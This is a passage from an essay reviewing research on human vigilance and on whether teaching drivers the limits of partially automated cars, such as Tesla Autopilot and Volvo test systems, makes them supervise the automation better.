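Knowing a system's limits can most clearly affect the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they act. The criterion depends on how often they expect a signal and how bad a miss or a false alarm would be for them. For a driver, a false alarm is an unneeded touch of the brake or tug on the wheel. A driver who has learned that the car may not stop for a stationary lorry has good reason to accept a few of these. That would help a driver who is looking at the lorry and waiting for the car to slow down.

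Accurate expectations can also be unhelpful. In many experiments the practice session contains far more signals than the real one, so people begin by expecting too many and gradually adjust their responses to the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this account. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement is people learning how rare signals really are. Someone who supervises a good system for months also learns, correctly, that it almost never fails, and that expectation competes with what they were taught about its limits.

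Training can raise people's expectations of finding a signal. In several experiments in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. What helped was practice at finding signals, and telling someone that signals exist might not have the same effect.

Practice can also improve sensitivity. Broadbent discussed a case in which watchers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next. He explained this as signals becoming easier to tell apart from ordinary events. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider gave people several hundred trials, until they could detect the target with little effort. The participants' performance then stayed steady through the session. This is the best laboratory evidence that training can prevent a decline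 in performance, but it depended on heavy practice with a consistent target. Drivers can't practise this way for every object that a car might fail to recognise.

Lowering the criterion does not help during a lapse, because a person who is thinking about a meeting isn't applying any criterion to the road until their attention returns. Whether knowing a system's limits can make lapses rarer depends on what causes them.

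### Overworked, bored or losing control

According to one family of theories, attention declines because watching is hard work. The watcher has to keep making difficult judgements from very little information, which uses up a limited mental resource faster than it can recover. In support, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, and others in which lack of sleep made the decline worse. If this is the main cause, a driver needs rest.

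Another group of theories explains the decline by boredom. With too little to do, people carry on mechanically and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. There is evidence for this as well. People report more off-task thinking as a session goes on, and some do better with a second task than without one. More varied or engaging tasks have also improved performance. If these theories are right, a list of situations to look out for might help a little, at least while the list is fresh.

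The two accounts make opposite predictions about the effect of adding work, and the results are mixed. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed many signals throughout. Some researchers therefore propose that performance holds up best at a moderate workload. One recent study found this pattern, but another attempt did not reproduce it.

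A third proposal is that resources are limited but do not run out. In this account, the mind wanders by default, and keeping attention on a dull task takes control. This control weakens over time, and the same resources go to other thoughts. The theory fits the experience of drifting off while feeling wide awake, but few studies have tested its central claim. One found a small correlation between declining control and declining vigilance, while another found that control did not decline at all.

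According to opportunity-cost theories, control over attention weakens because people continually weigh the value of the present task against whatever else they could be doing, usually without being aware of it. Watching a pointer that hardly ever skips soon seems less worthwhile than the alternatives. Knowing a system's limits might help, because a driver who understands what a missed failure could do might value watching more highly. But the benefit might not last. In one laboratory study, rewards improved vigilance only briefly.

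Klein and Feltmate doubt that any one explanation will prove sufficient, and think that several causes operate together in different proportions. That seems likely for drivers. A driver who is short of sleep, bored by an empty motorway and worried about work has at least three reasons to miss a stopped car ahead, and knowing that their own car might not brake for it doesn't remove any of them.

### Evidence from the body

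It is well established that sleepiness makes vigilance worse. A common laboratory test, in which people press a key as soon as a timer starts, can detect the effects of a single short night's sleep in as little as three minutes. Performance also varies with the time of day. Stimulants improve vigilance in people and other animals. Klein and Feltmate describe rats whose detection declined during a session until researchers gave them nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, and caffeine reduces it. Dolphins have kept detecting tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time.

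Spiders also lose interest over time, presumably not because they misunderstand the task. The animal studies make it hard to believe that wrong beliefs or poor motivation entirely explain the decrement. But they do not show that sleepiness explains the decline in a rested person, because caffeine could improve performance that had fallen for some other reason.

Measurements of blood flow suggest that attention declines because watching takes effort. In studies that Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed in 2008, researchers used ultrasound to track how fast blood moved through the arteries supplying the brain. Blood flow slowed during a watch as detections fell, but stayed steady in people who looked at the same display without having to detect anything, so time alone does not explain the slowing. Slower blood flow may not cause the missed signals, however, because a brain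 that has partly stopped doing the task would also need less blood.

Other claims about the body have weaker evidence. In the 1970s the psychologist Michael Posner published a graph that presented detection rates and the brain's electrical responses as if they came from one experiment, but Klein and Feltmate point out that the detection rates came from a visual task and the brain responses from a separate study of hearing. Another proposal is that active brain cells run short of glucose. But experiments in which people had low blood sugar found no effect on sustained attention, and defenders of the idea have had to suggest that the brain draws on a reserve.

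The quick recovery after the telephone call in Mackworth's experiment is also hard to explain if attention declines because some fuel runs out, since a call would not restore the fuel. A bodily cause remains possible, because arousal, the general state of being awake and ready to react, can change that quickly.

### Hancock's objection

Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, has argued that this decline in attention is "iatrogenic", a medical word for harm that treatment causes. In his view, psychologists create the decline by making people watch something dull that they did not choose, at a pace they can't control. If so, the decline reflects how people design monitoring tasks more than a defect in human attention.

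Several findings support him. People do better on vigilance tasks when they can set the pace. In one study, people checking mammograms, where missing a sign of cancer matters a great deal, did not get worse at detecting such signs over time. In 1952, the psychologist Brian Shackel took the clock test on several consecutive nights without sleep, and his performance never declined. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, he paced the room and counted the clicks instead of simply watching. When the hand was one space ahead of his count, he knew that it had skipped. The test gave him 15 seconds to respond, which was usually enough.

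Shackel knew no more about the signal than anyone else, but he did better because he had turned watching into counting. This is one man's recollection, and a driver with a few seconds to brake can't use his method, but it fits the idea that attention depends more on the task than on what people are told beforehand.

Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures occur outside the laboratory, in surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving. The original radar operators were not in an experiment either. The decrement is therefore not just a laboratory curiosity, but most of Hancock's point still holds, because somebody designed the radar patrols too. Supervising a Level 2 car is also a designed task. The driver chooses to switch the system on, but the carmaker has decided what is left to do, which is mostly waiting for rare events whose timing the driver can't control, and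 a decline in attention during that wait can kill people.

### Does the same decline happen in cars?

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had people watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. The participants' detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

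*Underload on the Road* was a small study, with 22 drivers and 15 hazards per drive, or one hazard every two or three minutes. People supervising a good system on real roads may wait hours for one, and they could perform worse because rare signals are generally harder to catch. On the other hand, simulated hazards can't hurt the driver, so people may be more attentive on real roads. The paper lists only automated driving, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from the automation and how much from looking at a simulated road for 40 minutes.

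In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue on real roads, both manually and with the Level 2 system on. The researchers measured how quickly the drivers responded to a separate detection task over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined over time, and more so with the automation on. Response times also differed between cars and were longest in the Volvo, which the researchers attribute to the design of the displays and controls.

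This is good evidence that partial automation adds to the ordinary effect of a long drive. But slower responses to an added task are only an indirect measure of missed hazards. Some drivers who respond to a test signal a fraction of a second later would still brake in time for a stopped lorry.

Drivers' reports fit both the hard-work theory and the boredom theory. Drivers in Greenlee and colleagues' study found monitoring stressful. In other experiments, people rated partially automated driving as less work than manual driving and said their minds wandered more. Both findings can be true, because watching can be easier than driving and still be tiring to keep up.

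In all these experiments, researchers assigned people a watching task, but drivers left to themselves may give up part of the task immediately. Morando and colleagues studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways in *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021). Right after the owners switched Autopilot on, their glances downwards and towards the centre of the dashboard increased above 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. A vigilance decrement develops over time, so it can't explain an immediate change. The owners had apparently decided, perhaps without much thought, that the car now needed less from them. Knowing the system's limits is more likely to influence that decision than to stop a slow drift of attention.

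A slower change takes place over weeks. In a four-week field trial (Reagan and colleagues, 2021), drivers became more likely to take their hands off the wheel or do something else as they got used to a car that both steered and controlled its speed. This looks more like automation complacency than fatigue, because a vigilance decrement would have reset with each night's sleep. Trials of this length tend to be small. For example, in *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people new to partial automation through a month with Tesla's Autopilot, and looked at how they behaved around the car's attention reminders.

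Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also blamed familiarity. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* quotes him as saying that serious accidents almost always involve an experienced user, and that the issue is "more one of complacency" than of not understanding what Autopilot can do. He added that such users think they know more about Autopilot than they do, which is also a lack of knowledge. Tesla has an interest in explanations that focus on the driver, and experienced users do much of the driving, which may partly explain why they are involved in so many of the accidents.

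### The case that Autopilot drivers stay vigilant

Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached a far more favourable conclusion in 2019. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, they filmed everyday driving in Teslas and matched the video with data from the cars. The drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 times Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in principle have led to a crash.

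They then judged how the driver had dealt with each one. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations. It reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 percent of cases and responded in time in another 4.5 percent, with the remaining 4.9 percent classed as "other". Drivers never responded late or missed the problem. Fridman and colleagues concluded that drivers did not trust the system so much that their "functional vigilance" suffered significantly.

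Functional vigilance includes both noticing critical signals and judging when and where to let the car drive itself. A driver who switches Autopilot off before every difficult junction but daydreams on empty stretches could therefore score well. This is a sensible measure because the aim is to avoid crashes. Knowing a system's limits could keep drivers safe by helping them choose when to use it, without making them more attentive, so the result contradicts the experiments of Greenlee and Biondi less directly than it first appears to.

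The method includes most of the problems that drivers noticed but may leave out many that they missed. The researchers found their tricky situations by looking at moments when Autopilot was switched off, and in most of these the driver must have noticed something. If a driver fails to see a car drifting towards the lane and the other car moves back by itself, Autopilot stays on and the lapse never enters the data.

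The situations also came up more often than they would with a highly reliable system. The cars covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them on Autopilot. If the 8,729 situations came from all the Autopilot miles, there was one about every 13 miles, or every 12 minutes at 65 miles an hour. Signals came more often than that in Mackworth's and Greenlee's experiments, and detection still declined, so the frequency of the situations doesn't explain why these drivers did so well. But a system that needs its driver once in 150 or 250 miles would produce less than a tenth as many situations. People generally find rarer signals harder to catch, so drivers may not do as well with such a system.

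The data also contained no crashes. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the study's 112,500 miles would probably have passed without a fatal crash even if Autopilot had made one many times as likely. The study can show how drivers handled common difficulties, but not how they would handle a rare silent failure on an otherwise easy stretch of road, like the one that killed Walter Huang.

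Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote The Drive's critique, also objected to the choice of drivers. Those who borrowed a car from MIT had passed criminal and driving record checks and received more training than ordinary buyers get. Those who used their own Teslas had volunteered, many through online enthusiast forums, and knew that cameras were filming them. Niedermeyer disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this had affected his view of the work, but his points about the sample still hold. Fridman and colleagues themselves warned that Tesla owners are unusually comfortable with technology, that the study had no teenage drivers, and that problems might appear over longer periods.

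They also offered an explanation more relevant to whether knowing a system's limits helps. Autopilot at the time made frequent mistakes, and drivers experimented with it in places it was not designed for. This may have taught them its weaknesses and so kept their functional vigilance high. If so, the study is some of the best evidence from real roads that familiarity with a system's faults helps people supervise it. But the same mistakes also gave drivers a steady supply of things to do. The data can't separate the effect of what drivers had learned from the effect of being kept busy, and better software would reduce both.

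## Do drivers who are taught the limits pay more attention?

There is little evidence so far that they do. Teaching drivers a system's limits reliably improves their scores on tests about the system. In the few experiments that also measured attention, lists of limits made no clear difference to where drivers looked or how much their minds wandered. In one small study, a lesson stressing that drivers were responsible for watching did lead them to take fewer long looks away from the road.

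That study compared two kinds of training. Limitation-focused training lists the situations in which a system may fail, as owner's manuals do. Responsibility-focused training stresses the driver's duty to watch and the consequences of not watching. Researchers have judged such training by test scores, trust, gaze, mind-wandering, how quickly drivers take over and, occasionally, crashes in a simulator. Training that improves one measure may do little for the others.

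### Better scores, similar decisions

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, gave 60 people in Pennsylvania a video lesson on adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping assistance and a Level 2 system. The lesson explained the controls and listed conditions in which each system was unreliable, such as fog, poor light and faded lane markings. A third got only this lesson. Another third also learned about drivers' failings, including overtrust and distraction. The rest first went through their wrong answers from an earlier test with the experimenter, then got the basic lesson.

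Scores rose in all three groups. On adaptive cruise control, the average rose from 70 to 82 percent with the basic lesson, from 75 to 86 percent with the material on drivers' failings, and from 62 to 91 percent with feedback. The last figure probably overstates the benefit of feedback, because the test after training repeated the questions from the first test, and this group had already heard the right answers.

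Everyone then drove a series of scenarios in a simulator, none longer than two minutes. They were told to switch a system off when they thought it had reached its limits. The three groups made the right decision between 68 and 72 percent of the time, with no significant difference between them. Performance varied much more with the situation than with the training. In heavy traffic 98 percent of drivers responded correctly, but only 48 percent did so where the lane markings had faded, and 43 percent in a dark tunnel.

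The drivers should have found it easy to use what they had learned, because they had taken the lesson that same day, knew that limits were coming and had nothing else to do. If half of them still left lane-keeping on when the markings faded, high test scores overstate how well people recognise a limit on the road.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of training. Every group had learned the limits, so it can't show whether the basic lesson led to better decisions than no lesson. The systems also worked normally throughout, and a driver who left the cruise control on in the tunnel and watched closely counted as wrong, although a sensible supervisor might do that.

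In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues taught another 60 people either by video or in a real car, and either by demonstration or with practice. People taught in the car gained more knowledge. No method led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the systems off. Responses were faster or steering was steadier in some comparisons, but not consistently.

### Reminding drivers that watching is their job

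In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) tested 40 drivers at the University of Toronto in a driving simulator that could steer and control its speed. Thirteen watched a video of about eight minutes focused on the system's limitations, 13 watched one of the same length focused on the driver's responsibilities, and 14 had no training. All of them had attention monitoring, which tracks a driver's gaze, head or hands and warns when the driver seems inattentive. In this study, a red eye symbol appeared after three seconds of looking away from the road, and beeping began after four.

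To give drivers a reason to look away from the road, the study let them do a phrase-matching task on a tablet beside the wheel and led them to believe that a cash bonus depended on both their driving and their matching. Each driver met eight events, usually about three minutes apart, in which another vehicle braked or moved into the lane. The automation could slow down in time in half of these events, and the driver had to act in the rest.

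The responsibility-focused group took fewer long glances at the tablet, meaning glances of three seconds or more.

| Measure | Responsibility-focused group compared with | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long glances before any sign of an event | No training | 75 percent fewer | 35 to 90 percent fewer |
| Long glances before any sign of an event | Limitation-focused | 65 percent fewer | 4 to 87 percent fewer |
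| Rate of long glances once signs were visible | No training | 84 percent lower | 41 to 96 percent lower |
| Odds of preparing or acting early when a vehicle moved into the lane | No training | 4.7 times as high | 1.6 to 13.8 times as high |

When drivers in this group took over, they also did so earlier than drivers in the other two groups. The limitation-focused group showed no statistically significant improvement over the untrained group on any measure of gaze or takeover.

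It is less clear whether the responsibility-focused group paid more attention overall. Before an event began to develop, its members spent about the same share of the time looking at the tablet as everyone else, but in shorter glances. Since the warning symbol appeared at three seconds, some of them may just have become better at looking up before it did. In the San Antonio crash, the driver's glances at the road prevented alerts from his car's monitor but were far too short to be useful.

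The responsibility-focused group also spent more time than the limitation-focused group looking at the vehicles that were about to cause trouble, and took over sooner. Wanting to avoid a beep wouldn't explain the earlier takeovers. The better explanation is that the video changed how these drivers divided their time between the tablet and the road.

That change did not measurably improve safety. Training had no significant effect on whether drivers took over, how hard they braked or how close they came to the vehicle in front. Only 16 collisions occurred in the whole experiment, too few to compare the groups.

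Chance may also have played a part. DeGuzman tested seven measures of gaze and tablet use for the period before each event, and training made a significant difference to one of them. If training did nothing and the seven measures were independent, at least one would still appear significant about 30 percent of the time. The same result also appeared once signs of an event were visible, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both results came from the same 40 people.

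The untrained drivers also had some knowledge of the limits. Before the measured drives, everyone took a practice drive with two sudden hazards, one of which the automation could not handle. DeGuzman included it so that people would adjust their trust to what the system could do. The untrained group may have learned from it much of what the limitation-focused video was supposed to teach, which could have hidden a benefit of that video.

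The responsibility-focused video also mentioned system limits. Both videos warned that the system might not cope with a vehicle changing lanes, and neither mentioned vehicles that were very slow or braked suddenly. The responsibility-focused group took over earlier in both kinds of event, but its extra gains, such as preparing to act, appeared only for lane changes. DeGuzman suggests testing a combination of the two approaches. The results fit the idea that knowing what to watch for helps drivers who already accept the job of watching.

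### Mind-wandering with nothing else to do

Gaze shows whether a driver has turned to a tablet, but not whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. In a Japanese experiment published in 2026, researchers asked about this directly. The 55 participants, who had never used a Level 2 system, heard a briefing of about five minutes and then supervised the automation for 15 minutes on a simulated motorway, with no tablet to distract them.

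One group heard only that the system would drive and that they had to monitor the road and take over when an alert sounded. A second group got a capability-focused briefing, which explained how the cameras detected other vehicles and why bad weather made them less accurate. The third got a limitation-focused briefing, which emphasised conditions where the system might perform poorly. At the end of the drive, the car in front braked too hard for the automation to handle, and an alarm signalled the driver to take over.

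| | Minimal instruction | Capability-focused | Limitation-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Mind-wandering, from 0 to 100 | 27.5 | 28.7 | 38.8 |
| Trust before the briefing, from 0 to 100 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| Trust after the drive | 68.0 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Median reaction to the alarm, in seconds | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The group that learned the limits reported the most mind-wandering, although the researchers had predicted that learning them would reduce it. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. The briefings also did not significantly change how systematically people scanned the road and mirrors. The capability-focused group looked more at the car's own displays and reacted faster to the alarm than the limitation-focused group, but not significantly faster than the group with minimal instruction.

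The limitation-focused briefing described fog, rain and similar conditions, none of which occurred during the drive. The researchers suggest that some participants watched for those conditions instead of monitoring continuously. If so, drivers who know when a system is likely to fail may pay less attention the rest of the time. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a larger study that found a clear difference in mind-wandering.

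The briefings also gave a false impression of many Level 2 systems. They told participants that the system would sound an alert when it reached its limits, though the longer versions warned that the alert might come late. Someone who believes this has less reason to watch closely. Because the emergency began with an alarm, the reaction times measure how quickly people answered a takeover request, not who would have noticed a silent failure.

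The measure of mind-wandering was also crude. Participants answered one question from memory just after an emergency, which may have changed how they remembered the quiet fifteen minutes before it. That period is short compared with a long motorway journey, so an effect that took longer to develop would not have appeared.

Trust rose in all three groups during the session, and the briefings made no significant difference to the increase. People whose trust grew more also tended to report more mind-wandering, although the correlation was weak (0.30). Growing trust may have made people feel they could stop concentrating. Or they may have daydreamed, come to no harm and trusted the car more as a result.

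### Descriptions that promise too much

Descriptions of a system can change how people use it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that compare cautious descriptions with optimistic ones.

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, varied what drivers were told about a car's automated steering separately from how well it worked. They told 96 drivers at Virginia Tech either that they would probably need to help with the steering or that they would need to do so only rarely. Each then drove a car whose automated steering was either poor or good. Half the drivers therefore had an accurate description, and the rest expected too much or too little.

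During a 45-minute drive on public roads, drivers who had heard the optimistic description were more likely to have their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the steering they used. The odds were about three times as high, but the 95 percent interval ran from 1.0 to 9.3, so the real effect could be very small or very large. The description had no significant effect on how much these drivers looked away from the road.

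The drivers then moved to a test track, where the researchers asked them to text and watch videos during some of the laps. Here the description did affect where drivers looked. When the steering was good, drivers who had heard the optimistic description spent 6.4 percentage points more of the time looking away than those who had heard the cautious one. When the steering was poor, the difference was not significant. An optimistic description may lead drivers to look away most when the car steers well enough to make it believable.

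Halfway through the track session, either the car drifted over the edge of its lane or the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal a much slower one. The car gave no warning. Drivers who had heard the cautious description did not respond significantly faster than the others. In 13 cases the driver had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenters stepped in. Some drivers were looking straight at the slow vehicle and had noticed the problem, but waited for the cruise control to handle it. They later explained that they had wanted to "see what the car would do".

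An experimenter and a safety driver rode in the car throughout, which may have made people more careful or more willing to rely on the automation. The public-road results also come from only three 15-second samples of each person's driving.

DeGuzman describes two similar experiments. In a simulator study by Körber and colleagues (2018), people whose training played down a system's limits trusted it more and took longer to respond to a stationary vehicle. Drivers with higher trust looked more at another display and less at the road. In the other experiment, by Singer and Jenness (2020), some drivers learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" and others about the same system called "DriveAssist", with descriptions to match the names. The AutonoDrive group was more likely to expect the system to handle situations it could not, and spent more time with their hands off the wheel.

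These results are the best evidence that a message can affect attention as well as test scores. But they don't show that a warning about limits makes people watch more than they would with no message. When one group hears a cautious description and the other an optimistic one, the difference could come entirely from optimism making people less careful. Under either explanation, carmakers have fairly good reason not to oversell a system.

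### Experiments in which training helped

Other studies have found benefits from knowing the limits, mostly when something goes wrong in front of the driver. DeGuzman reports that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2015) found that drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they met one in a simulator. This would be expected if knowing the limits helps drivers recognize situations the system can't handle.

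Carney and colleagues (2022) compared training with experience. They recruited people who had just bought a car with adaptive cruise control and tested them six months later, alongside two groups who had never used it. One of these groups had a short lesson based on an owner's manual, and the other had no training. The trained group knew the most and took over fastest in a simulator, followed by the owners and then the untrained group. The owners had therefore learned less from six months of trial and error than the trained group had from a short lesson. But the trained group had not spent six months using a system that nearly always worked, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lesson they would have retained after doing so.

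There is also some evidence that training improves where drivers look. Manser and colleagues (2019), whose work the AAA Foundation reviews, compared reading a manual, watching an expert's demonstration and watching a multimedia presentation. All three appeared to help, including with how drivers scanned the road while the automation was on. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Zahabi and colleagues in which video lessons did more to reduce women's glances away from the road, while simulator practice was more useful for men. That difference between men and women needs to be replicated before anyone designs a course around it.

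The teaching method seems to matter less than one might expect. In one experiment that DeGuzman describes, drivers who watched videos on a car's screen learned no more than drivers who read the manual, and spent about as much time looking away from the road. In Singer and Jenness's study, people who had a demonstration on the road called it more useful than the other methods, but then drove with their hands off the wheel and their foot away from the pedals more than people who had read or watched the same material, perhaps because seeing the system work had reassured them.

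Telling drivers about their responsibilities can also lead them to use automation more. Zheng and colleagues (2023) added information about the driver's role to a basic lesson on adaptive cruise control. People who received this information trusted the system more and used it more in a simulator. This could be good if they also supervised the system well, but greater use and trust don't show that they did.

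### Why knowing more may not mean watching more

Most of a system's limits apply only in certain conditions. Knowing that the steering may fail where lane markings fade helps a driver who sees faded markings, but nothing reminds the driver of that limit when the markings are clear.

A reminder of responsibility, such as "keep watching", applies as much on an empty motorway as in fog, and drivers can follow it without identifying a particular hazard. This may be why it affected glances at a tablet but a list of limits did not. Looking at a tablet is largely a choice, so an instruction can influence it.

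The same reminder may not prevent mind-wandering, which people seldom choose. DeGuzman found the one encouraging result but did not measure mind-wandering. The Japanese experiment, the only direct test of mind-wandering, had no group whose briefing focused on the driver's duty to watch.

Experience with a system can also outweigh what drivers are taught about it. In a survey, DeGuzman found that among people who did not own a car with these systems, knowledge of what the systems could do was related to trust, and trust was related to willingness to do other things while driving. Among owners, knowledge had no significant influence on trust. Owners had presumably based their opinion on daily use, when the system usually worked. A survey can't prove this, because people who buy such cars may already differ from others, but the explanation fits the Japanese experiment, where trust rose most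 after a short practice drive with the automation, whatever the briefing had emphasised.

Understanding how the system works may not help much either. Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) found that drivers who had learned how the sensors worked and how far they reached were no better at deciding when to take over than drivers who had learned nothing. The researchers thought people had trouble applying this information while traffic was changing around them. The Japanese participants who heard how the cameras worked did react faster than those who heard about limits, but they were responding to an alarm.

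Training can even have the wrong effect. In an online study, DeGuzman showed people videos about either the systems' limitations or the driver's responsibility, then asked how they would use the systems. Fifteen percent said they would be more likely to do other things while the automation was on, though just under half of these people named activities that would not take their eyes off the road. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, but some of these people had evidently taken a safety lesson as a description of how much the car could do for them.

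Both videos made people trust the systems less in situations where they might fail. The limitation-focused video also reduced trust in situations that the systems should handle, and people who had never used the systems were the most likely to lose interest in trying them. Drivers who never turn the automation on avoid lapses in supervising it, but they also miss any safety benefit it offers.

### How quickly drivers forget

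DeGuzman cites a 2015 study by Beggiato and colleagues for the finding that drivers forget limits they never experience. This is a serious problem for teaching people about rare failures. A driver who meets faded lane markings every week is regularly reminded that the steering may work poorly there, but nothing similar reminds a driver who has never come up behind a stopped vehicle at full speed of that far more dangerous limit. As automation improves, drivers will meet fewer of its limits and have more time to forget them.

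In the online study, 10 to 15 minutes after the videos, people who had watched the limitation-focused one were more inclined than the responsibility-focused group to say that the system would not work, even in situations where it should. At least four weeks later, this difference had gone. In the simulator study, there was no significant difference when knowledge was tested an hour and a half to two hours after the videos. DeGuzman thinks that the effect may last less than a couple of hours, or that driving with the automation may have removed it.

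Participants' wariness faded in the online study, which is not quite the same as forgetting facts. The two kinds of training did not differ in how well people told real limits from false ones, so the study can't show how many individual limits they remembered a month later. But if the lesson is meant to make people watch more carefully, wariness that disappears within weeks is a poor basis for that.

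Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013) in which people read a correct account of adaptive cruise control, an idealised one that left out possible failures, or one that included problems that would never occur. With experience, all three groups moved towards an accurate understanding of the system, but the initial descriptions had a lasting effect on how much they trusted and accepted it. People also monitored the system less after using it for a long time, even though their understanding of it had become more accurate.

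Repeating the lesson in the car might help. In its 2025 on-road study, the AAA Foundation offered some drivers short interactive messages at set points along a 107-mile route, and others a video to watch while parked. Everyone also had a simple booklet on the passenger seat, and all the materials were optional. More than 80 percent of the drivers who were offered the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and drivers were significantly more likely to report using the messages than the video or the booklet.

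This makes interactive training a promising way to reach people who would never open a manual. If later research shows that the messages work, a car could repeat them after the first week. The researchers chose a quiet route and played the messages only on straight stretches without merging traffic. A version for ordinary cars would have to find such moments by itself, or the messages might distract drivers.

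### What small studies can and cannot rule out

Most of these experiments had between 13 and 20 people in each group. Studies that small can miss a benefit that would matter on the road. If a briefing focused on limitations nearly halved mind-wandering, from 27.5 to 15 on the Japanese scale, a study with 20 people in each group and answers as varied as those in the experiment would have less than a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

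Drivers given the limitation-focused briefing reported more mind-wandering on average. Based on the published averages and the spread of the answers, a rough 95 percent interval for the briefing's effect runs from about 2 points less mind-wandering to about 25 points more. The briefing could have a small benefit, no effect or a considerable harm, but a large benefit is unlikely, at least for a five-minute briefing, a 15-minute drive and a question answered from memory.

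The finding that limitation-focused training did not reduce long glances deserves less weight. In DeGuzman's experiment, the responsibility-focused group took 75 percent fewer long glances than the untrained group and 65 percent fewer than the limitation-focused group, so the limitation-focused group took nearly 30 percent fewer than the untrained group. That difference was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, but a reduction of that size would be useful if real. The experiment gives some reason to prefer the responsibility-focused video, but it does not show that the limitation-focused video was useless.

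Crashes would be the most convincing measure, but they are the hardest to study. Suppose that one untrained driver in 100 has a crash in a year because of poor supervision, and that a course halves the risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 trained and 4,700 untrained drivers for a year. If only one untrained driver in 1,000 has such a crash, they would need about 47,000 in each group. The largest experiment described here had 96 drivers, who each took part for about four hours.

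## Does meeting a failure teach more than being told about it?

It probably does, at least for the kind of failure people have met and for the next few hours. In experiments, people who had seen an automated system fail tended to supervise it better afterwards than people who had only been told that it could fail.

Manuals, videos and briefings can only describe a system's limits. A driver who has read that a car may not brake for a stopped lorry can repeat this in a test, but one who has felt the car carry on towards a stopped lorry may expect it to happen again. On a Swedish test track, some drivers who had heard a detailed description of their car's limits still watched it drive into an obstacle.

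### Half an hour of good driving

Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars published the track experiments, which tested 106 drivers, in 2018. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed two of the experiments, with 76 of those drivers, moment by moment in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation and drove almost perfectly for half an hour. The participant could take over at any time by steering or braking.

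The researchers had told all 76 about the system's limits. Sixteen read written instructions and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training. They learned that they had to supervise continuously and step in when needed, and were given examples of what the car could not handle, including potholes and objects in the lane. If they looked away for too long or too often during the drive, the dashboard displayed a message to watch the road.

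After 30 minutes the car came over a crest, and the driver could see an object in the lane about 11 seconds ahead, either a rubbish bag or a stationary inflatable car. The car in front soon hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane when it was about three seconds away. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, a kind of silent failure that the drivers had heard about. Twenty-one of them hit the object.

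| Drivers who crashed | Stationary car | Rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Could take their hands off | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

Drivers hit the stationary car about as often as the bag, though some may have decided that a bag was not worth swerving for. Keeping their hands on the wheel did not help them avoid a crash. Thin instructions cannot explain all the crashes either. The 16 people who had only read about the limits were all in the group of 31, so at least 12 of the 60 with classroom training crashed.

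### Watching and waiting

Only one of the 76 drivers looked away from the road in the last two seconds. Yet 10 of the 21 who crashed never began to steer, and none of the 21 braked.

Afterwards, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the obstacle but wrongly predicts that the car will deal with it. This is one of the four ways to miss a failure, the one in which a driver watches the truck and waits for the car to slow down.

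The drivers also rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. Of the 76 drivers, 46 had high trust, and all 21 who crashed were in that group. Pipkorn and colleagues used video to compare how drivers with high and low trust reacted.

| Median time before reaching the object, in seconds | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Put hands on the wheel, if they were off it | 2.4 | 1.2 |
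| Began to steer | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The two groups apparently noticed something unusual at about the same time, but the drivers with high trust began steering 0.8 seconds later than the other group. At 70 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 16 metres in that time.

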